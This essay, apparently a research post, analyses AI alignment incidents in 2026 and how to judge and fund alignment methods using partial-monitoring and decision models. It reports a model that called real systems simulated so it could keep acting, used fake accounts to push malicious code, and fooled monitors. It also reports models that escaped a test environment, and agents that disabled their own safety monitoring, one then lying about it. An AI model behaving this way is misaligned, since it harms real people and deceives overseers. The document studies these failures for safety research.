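Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed its mind in a longer assessment, in which it reran the model from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding transcript were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

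The company had the same transcript in July, so only its interpretation (φ) changed. The case also shows that counting how often a model mentions a test can mislead, since a model may write that its surroundings are simulated either because it has detected a test or as an excuse.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn" of misalignment this severe. More of the same tests would probably not have helped. UK AISI had a similar incident when it ran a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. It reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to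 approve malicious code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the problem appeared in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. At that rate, just twenty runs of the right tests would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing it. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

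It has since built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure is too high an estimate for real systems if the models would hold back there, but it may be about right if they would convince themselves that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

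Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested. Its successors behaved better, and Anthropic thinks changes to its training methods explain much of the improvement. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, which supports this view. XenoSpectrum reports, however, that the two organisations disagree over whether the newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

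### What OpenAI's incidents reveal, and what they leave out

A larger incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the attack surprised officials. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

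MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises a later investigation of the attack by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An audit of one model in one conversation can't show how hundreds of agents will behave together, however many times an evaluator repeats it.

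On 20 October, OpenAI described two other cases, from its everyday work, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be a benign excess of persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Ben would count both cases as failures, but someone who wants to know what the agents were trying to do would still be unsure what the cases showed.

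Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. The dates could mean that its models improved over the summer, or that the company had not yet found or published the later cases. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the number of cases alone. In the beta formula, 19 failures add 19 to b, but a depends on how many times the agents behaved well in comparable situations, which a list of incidents doesn't include.

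A company can report only the incidents it finds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for roughly seven months. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

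Outside investigators face a similar problem if the company controls the data. In the Hugging Face case, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete records. The AI agents that helped analyse those records repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Developers have begun to allow more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. Such investigations can find cases that a company overlooked or preferred not to publish, but only if someone kept a record.

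### Agreeing that the risk is low

The incidents changed Anthropic's overall assessment only slightly. The company had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low because the incidents had made the company less certain, and Anthropic kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with several claims. According to the report, models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly. It also says that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and partly because of its tests. If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, the report says, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests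 more often than Anthropic believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

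The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

An invented example shows why this kind of agreement provides little evidence about a training method. Ana and Carla both estimate the risk of a catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities: that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and that the safeguards would fail to stop it.

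| | Model is misaligned | It could cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once the second probability is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Carla | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |

Ana and Carla both put the risk at one in a thousand, but Ana thinks the training almost certainly worked, while Carla thinks there is an even chance that it failed. If they later agree that a new model trained the same way has a 60 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, their estimates of the risk from it will differ by a factor of 50.

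A year without a catastrophe would not show who was right about the training. On Carla's numbers, even a misaligned model would cause no catastrophe 99.8 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. Smaller incidents are more informative because a model doesn't need exceptional abilities to cause them, although they may be evidence of recklessness and only weak evidence of hidden aims.

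METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capability, along with experience of earlier models, as a reason for agreeing that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk. When METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but METR could not take it into account because Anthropic didn't find it until August.

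People can reach the same rating while agreeing even less about the evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards at length, tentatively accepts the low rating for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He cites a METR estimate that AI now speeds up AI research inside Anthropic to about 1.9 times its pace without AI. If so, limited capability may not keep the risk low for long.

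## Whether disagreement over success strengthens the case for keeping alternatives

Experiments, planted flaws and incident records have not shown which success criterion to trust, so funders and developers have to decide how many alignment methods to support while researchers still disagree. The usual argument for diversity in science justifies supporting several methods only temporarily, and a disputed criterion makes it unclear when that support should end.

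### Why the usual argument needs an agreed end

Zollman wrote in 2010 that diversity should last long enough that researchers "do not discard theories too quickly", but not so long that it keeps them from settling on one. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* likewise describes transient diversity as parallel exploration that lasts until the community has identified the best theory and converged on it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* applies the idea to teams in general, describing how habit, noisy communication and sparse networks can all help by keeping more solutions under consideration before a team agrees.

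In the bandit model, the search ends when no one thinks the other method is better, so nobody has to decide when to stop. The search may end too early, but everyone counts the same thing. If Ana counts benchmark results, Ben counts audits, and Carla counts probe readings, each can finish at a different time and with a different method. The community then never identifies the best method.

A field that disagrees over what counts as success can look as if it is still exploring. Suppose 20 researchers work on two methods. In one community, each researcher divides her time equally between the methods. In another, ten use only method A because it does better on benchmarks, and ten use only method B because it does better in audits. The Shannon entropy of the methods in use is 1 bit in both communities, but each camp in the second stopped exploring once its own measure favoured one method, perhaps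 after a lucky run. Asking what result would make someone change methods is a more useful way to find out whether a field is exploring than counting the methods.

Camps can still correct each other's mistakes if they record each other's measures. In the first bandit example, Ana's estimate of a method's success rate fell to 11/25, or 0.44, so she gave the method up, although its true rate was 55 per cent. Suppose her estimate came from benchmark results, and another camp keeps using the method because it does well in audits. If that camp also runs the benchmark and 55 of its next 100 trials succeed, Ana's estimate rises to 66/125, or 0.53, and she returns to the method. If the camp records only audits, her estimate stays at 0.44 permanently. Running one more benchmark on a finished model costs much less than training another model, so camps that record each other's measures can cheaply get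 some of the benefits of exploration from their split.

### What a second method is worth

Suppose a funder has to choose between two methods and two criteria, only one of which is valid, meaning that it measures what everyone cares about. Method A scores 0.9 on criterion 1 and 0.3 on criterion 2. Method B scores 0.6 on both. The funder thinks criterion 1 is valid with probability 0.6, so A is worth

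0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

and B is worth 0.60. If the funder supports both and learns which criterion is valid before making a final choice, she will pick A in the first case and B in the second, which is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

Keeping B alive therefore gains 0.12. If she never learns which criterion is valid, she will pick A anyway and gain nothing.

Disagreement over success strengthens the case for keeping alternatives here, because a funder who was certain of criterion 1 would have no reason to keep B. But keeping B helps only if the disagreement ends in time. If the chance of that is q, the gain is 0.12q. If supporting B means giving up 0.03 on the same scale, it is worth doing only when q is above 25 per cent.

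The result also depends on how sure the funder is of criterion 1.

| Probability that criterion 1 is valid | A alone | B alone | Both, if the dispute ends in time | Gain from keeping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

B becomes the better single choice when the probability falls below 0.5, and keeping a second method is most valuable at exactly 0.5. It adds nothing if both criteria rank the methods the same way. For example, if B scored only 0.2 on criterion 2, A would rank higher on both. Criteria seem to differ mainly in how they rank two good methods, so this argument supports keeping close rivals rather than every proposed method.

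Two entrenched camps do worse than either policy. The next table goes back to a probability of 0.6 and leaves out the cost of the second method.

| Arrangement | Dispute ends in time | Dispute never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts criterion 1 and uses A | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The community develops both methods, then chooses | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Half use A, half use B, and nobody ever switches | 0.63 | 0.63 |

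The camps maintain as many methods as the community in the second row, but they get no benefit from new evidence.

### Learning without seeing the losses

The example doesn't explain how anyone could find out which method is better when no one sees the true payoff. Partial monitoring, a branch of learning theory, studies this problem. For instance, a seller who names a price learns whether the buyer accepts it but not how much more the buyer would have paid.

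In each round the learner chooses an action, sees a signal and suffers a loss that stays hidden. Her regret is her total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) sorted all games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes by how fast worst-case regret grows under the best strategy. The last column ignores constant factors.

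| Class | What the learner faces | Growth of regret over T rounds | Regret at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | She can learn enough from actions that might themselves be best | √T | 32 |
| Hard | She has to take costly actions to learn enough | T^(2/3) | 100 |
| Hopeless | No combination of signals identifies the best action | T | 1,000 |

An ordinary bandit problem is easy because the learner observes its loss directly. In a hopeless game, the learner's average loss per round never approaches that of the best action.

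The signals are sufficient if the learner can always work out the difference in loss between two competing actions from how often each signal appears:

difference in loss = w₁ × frequency of signal 1 + w₂ × frequency of signal 2 + …

The weights w must be the same whatever the true frequencies of the outcomes. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) explain in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* that in easy games the learner needs only signals from actions at least as good as the two she is comparing.

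One of Bartók and colleagues' examples is a "hopeless" game, in which the learner may never be able to tell which action is better. Action 1 loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points, depending on which of six outcomes occurs, and action 2 loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The learner can identify the first four outcomes, but the last two look the same. Suppose she sees outcome 1 in 45 per cent of rounds and the ambiguous signal in the rest. If the ambiguous rounds are all outcome 5, action 1 loses 3.2 points on average and action 2 loses 3.8. If they are all outcome 6, action 1 loses 3.75 and action 2 loses 3.25. The better action differs between the two cases, but she would see the same signals in both, however long she played. A clean audit can be ambiguous in the same way, since it may come from a sound model or from one that hides its flaw.

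The theory is also encouraging, because only the differences between actions' losses matter. In one of Di Gennaro and colleagues' examples, the learner sees a blend of an action's own loss and the average loss of all the actions. Suppose two training methods fail 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and a test's reading is nine parts the average rate and one part the method's own rate. The readings are 31 and 29 per cent. Multiplying their difference by ten gives the correct gap of 20 points, though with noisy results it would take about 100 times as many trials to measure the gap equally well. A test that distorts every method's results equally can therefore still rank them. It misleads when it understates failures more for some methods than for others, as it would if one kind of training made half its failures harder to find.

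But partial monitoring drops only part of the observable-payoff assumption. In Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause's (2023) *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, the learner doesn't see her reward but does know how the signals relate to it. Ben and Carla disagree about that relation. Ben guessed earlier that unsafe models pass an audit 20 per cent of the time, and Carla guessed 90 per cent. On those guesses, if half of a method's models are sound, Carla would need about 64 times as many audits as Ben to estimate that share equally well. If she thought unsafe models passed just as often as sound ones, audits would tell her nothing. So in disagreeing over φ, the reading of a result, they now also disagree about which kind of game they are playing.

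### When to pay for information alone

In hard games, a player benefits from taking some actions only for what they reveal. Suppose that in each round a developer can either release models trained by A or B, which teaches it nothing about their alignment, or run an investigation that compares the methods but produces nothing to sell. Bartók and colleagues classify a similar game, in which one action reveals the outcome, as hard.

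A rough calculation shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. After n investigations, the estimated difference between the methods is typically wrong by about 1/√n, so in the worst case the developer loses about that much in every later round. If each investigation costs one unit, the total loss is about

n + T/√n

For 1,000 rounds, the total loss is smallest with about 63 investigations, when it is 189. It would be 326 with only 10 investigations and 358 with 300. The best number of investigations and the minimum total loss both grow in proportion to T^(2/3). The best share of effort to spend on investigation falls from about 14 per cent for 100 rounds to 6 per cent for 1,000 and 0.6 per cent for a million. If alignment researchers will get only a few chances to choose a method for frontier models, they should spend a larger share of their effort on tests than a field that can learn over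 many rounds.

Researchers in the standard network models never make such investigations, because they always use the method they think is better. Kirschner and colleagues note that even two more adventurous bandit strategies fail in some partial monitoring games. One of these strategies picks the action that looks best on optimistic assumptions, and the other picks each action as often as it is likely to be best. Neither would choose an action that is certainly second-rate, however much it might reveal. Kirschner and colleagues recommend setting the chance of taking each action so as to minimize

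(expected regret)² / expected information

Suppose that, in the funding example, a one-round test would show for certain which criterion is valid but produce nothing else. The expected regret is 0.78 for testing and 0.12 for using A, which reveals nothing. The ratio is smallest if the funder tests with a probability of 18 per cent in each round until she has her answer. Testing raises expected regret by 0.66 once and lowers it by 0.12 in every later round, so it yields a net gain after six later rounds.

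### More methods or better tests

The same example can be used to compare a grant for a new method with a grant for a better test. Method C scores 0.7 on both criteria. Method D is a specialist that scores 0.3 on criterion 1 and 0.95 on criterion 2.

| Methods available | No test | Test that names the valid criterion 80% of the time | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
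| A, B and C | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| A, B and D | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Without a test, C is a modest improvement and D adds nothing, because nobody would have enough reason to choose it. With a perfect test, D adds 0.14 and C only 0.04. So while the criterion is in dispute, funders who want more methods should look for ones that do reasonably well by every serious criterion. Methods that specialize in one criterion become worth having when there is some prospect of finding out which criterion is right.

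The test is useful only if it identifies the valid criterion more than 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the funder will choose A whatever the result. Planted-flaw tests are an obvious way to compare criteria, but if the planted flaws don't resemble natural ones, the tests' accuracy could fall below such a threshold without anyone noticing.

No test helps in a hopeless game, but some strategies still lose less than others, as *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) points out. A funder who always uses A falls 0.3 short of the best choice if criterion 2 is valid, and one who always uses B falls 0.3 short if criterion 1 is valid. Using each method half the time limits the shortfall to 0.15 in either case, but lowers the expected value from 0.66 to 0.63. This is a reason to keep two methods in use permanently, as insurance rather than exploration. Such insurance makes sense when harms are limited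 and add up. If a single misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, a second method might only add another way for things to go wrong.

### Which diversity policies still work

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, review the ways network models keep several methods in use and ask which of these policies real communities should adopt. They acknowledge that bandit models make successes and failures easy to see and compare, while real scientific evidence often leaves room for debate. The table adds an assessment of how each policy would fare if researchers also disagreed about success.

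| Policy or mechanism | Wu and O'Connor's view | Under a disputed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Funders reserve some money for less promising work | Recommended | Depends on whose idea of "promising" funders use |
| Lotteries among acceptable proposals | Useful where experts disagree | Work well if the entry bar doesn't rest on one criterion |
| Companies share their research | Recommended | More valuable, if they share raw records |
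| Greater demographic diversity and more support for marginalized researchers | Recommended | May bring in neglected criteria but can't choose between them |
| Less communication | Usually too costly | Useful for keeping tests independent |
| Stubbornness and confirmation bias | Too risky to promote | Can make a temporary split permanent |

Wu and O'Connor's main proposal is that funders put most of their money into the leading approach and smaller sums into others. But the leading approach is method A if the panel accepts criterion 1 and method B if it accepts criterion 2. Lotteries partly avoid this difficulty. In a typical lottery, funders reject clearly weak proposals, may accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Where the criterion is disputed, they could reject only proposals that look weak by every serious criterion.

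Wu and O'Connor draw on medical ethics to suggest another way to divide the work. Doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, so when a field is split, funders could pay different researchers to test the treatment each prefers. If the researchers also measure success differently, this could simply finance two camps. Funders could avoid that by requiring each group to report results on the other's criterion.

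Wu and O'Connor oppose limiting communication in general, partly because researchers would lose useful data just when good data is hard to get. They make an exception for robustness checks. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked in isolation to produce images of a black hole. Each team developed its own method, practised on test data, then analysed the real data before comparing its image with the others. The isolation preserved variety in tests rather than theories, and variety in tests is what a field most needs when its criterion for success is disputed. Benchmark, audit and interpretability teams could likewise assess the same models without seeing each other's verdicts. Their agreement would then be better evidence, unless all three could miss the same kind of hidden flaw.

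Industry matters more in alignment than in many other sciences, because companies train the most capable models. In a model of Wu's, a small group that reads everyone's results but keeps its own secret tends to do better than the rest, since the others have less evidence and so explore for longer. She and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to share their research, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to do the research. For alignment, sharing transcripts and, where possible, access to the models would be important. Carla can't learn what she wants to know from a company's benchmark percentage, but she could apply her own criterion to the underlying records.

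Companies can also exploit a diversity of methods. Wu and O'Connor cite work showing that when scientists use a variety of methods, an industry can fund only those whose findings suit it, without anyone falsifying results. Disagreement over the success criterion makes such exploitation easier, because a developer can promote whichever respectable criterion its model satisfies.

Mild stubbornness helps in the standard models because enough failures overcome it, but someone who sticks to her own success criterion may never see a result that counts against it. Wu and O'Connor mention earlier work in which researchers with a permanent bias prevent a group from ever agreeing. This kind of stubbornness would be hard to distinguish from an honest belief that one's criterion is right.

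### The case against keeping alternatives

When the number of trials is fixed, each additional method leaves fewer for the others. If a field can run 400 trials and each method succeeds about half the time, testing two methods 200 times each gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for the difference between their success rates. Dividing the same trials among eight methods raises the standard error for any pair to 10 points, so a real advantage of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from luck. This matters most for frontier models, where trials are few and expensive.

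A common metric also lets people build on each other's results. In the funding example, accepting criterion 1 is better than a permanent split, despite a 40 per cent chance that it is wrong. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* finds that mixed standards have advantages of their own, and mixed tastes can keep a second good method in use, but neither is a strong reason for diversity when everyone wants the same thing. If developers must choose a training method before anyone can settle the dispute, q is close to zero and keeping the second method mostly uses up resources.

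Evidence is mixed on whether keeping several approaches helps when everyone measures success the same way. Wu and O'Connor cite an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six people built new technologies out of earlier ones. Teams whose members saw all of each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups were generally worse at solving problems.

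Experiments with AI agents have given conflicting results too. In Chen and colleagues' study, starting agents from five different human ideas did not improve their score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite a few months earlier in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days when each began with a different, deliberately vague research direction.

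A similar team without assigned directions soon settled on a few ideas and progressed more slowly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the undirected team's final score as almost three times the human score, which would put it somewhat below 0.7. Assigned directions kept the agents' ideas varied, whereas Chen and colleagues' teams soon lost their variety. That could explain why breadth helped in one study and not the other, but the tasks also differed, and Wen and colleagues describe only one team for each condition.

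Wen and colleagues' result weakens the claim that a shared score makes breadth unnecessary. It doesn't show that breadth helps when people disagree about the score, because the agents all pursued the same score. Anthropic says it chose the problem for its single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

The work also cost only about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, so cost is a weaker objection to trying more methods on small models than it used to be. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and trying ideas to designing evaluations, and their results illustrate why. When they transferred the best method to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The next best method worked on mathematics but made results worse on programming. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with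 Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.
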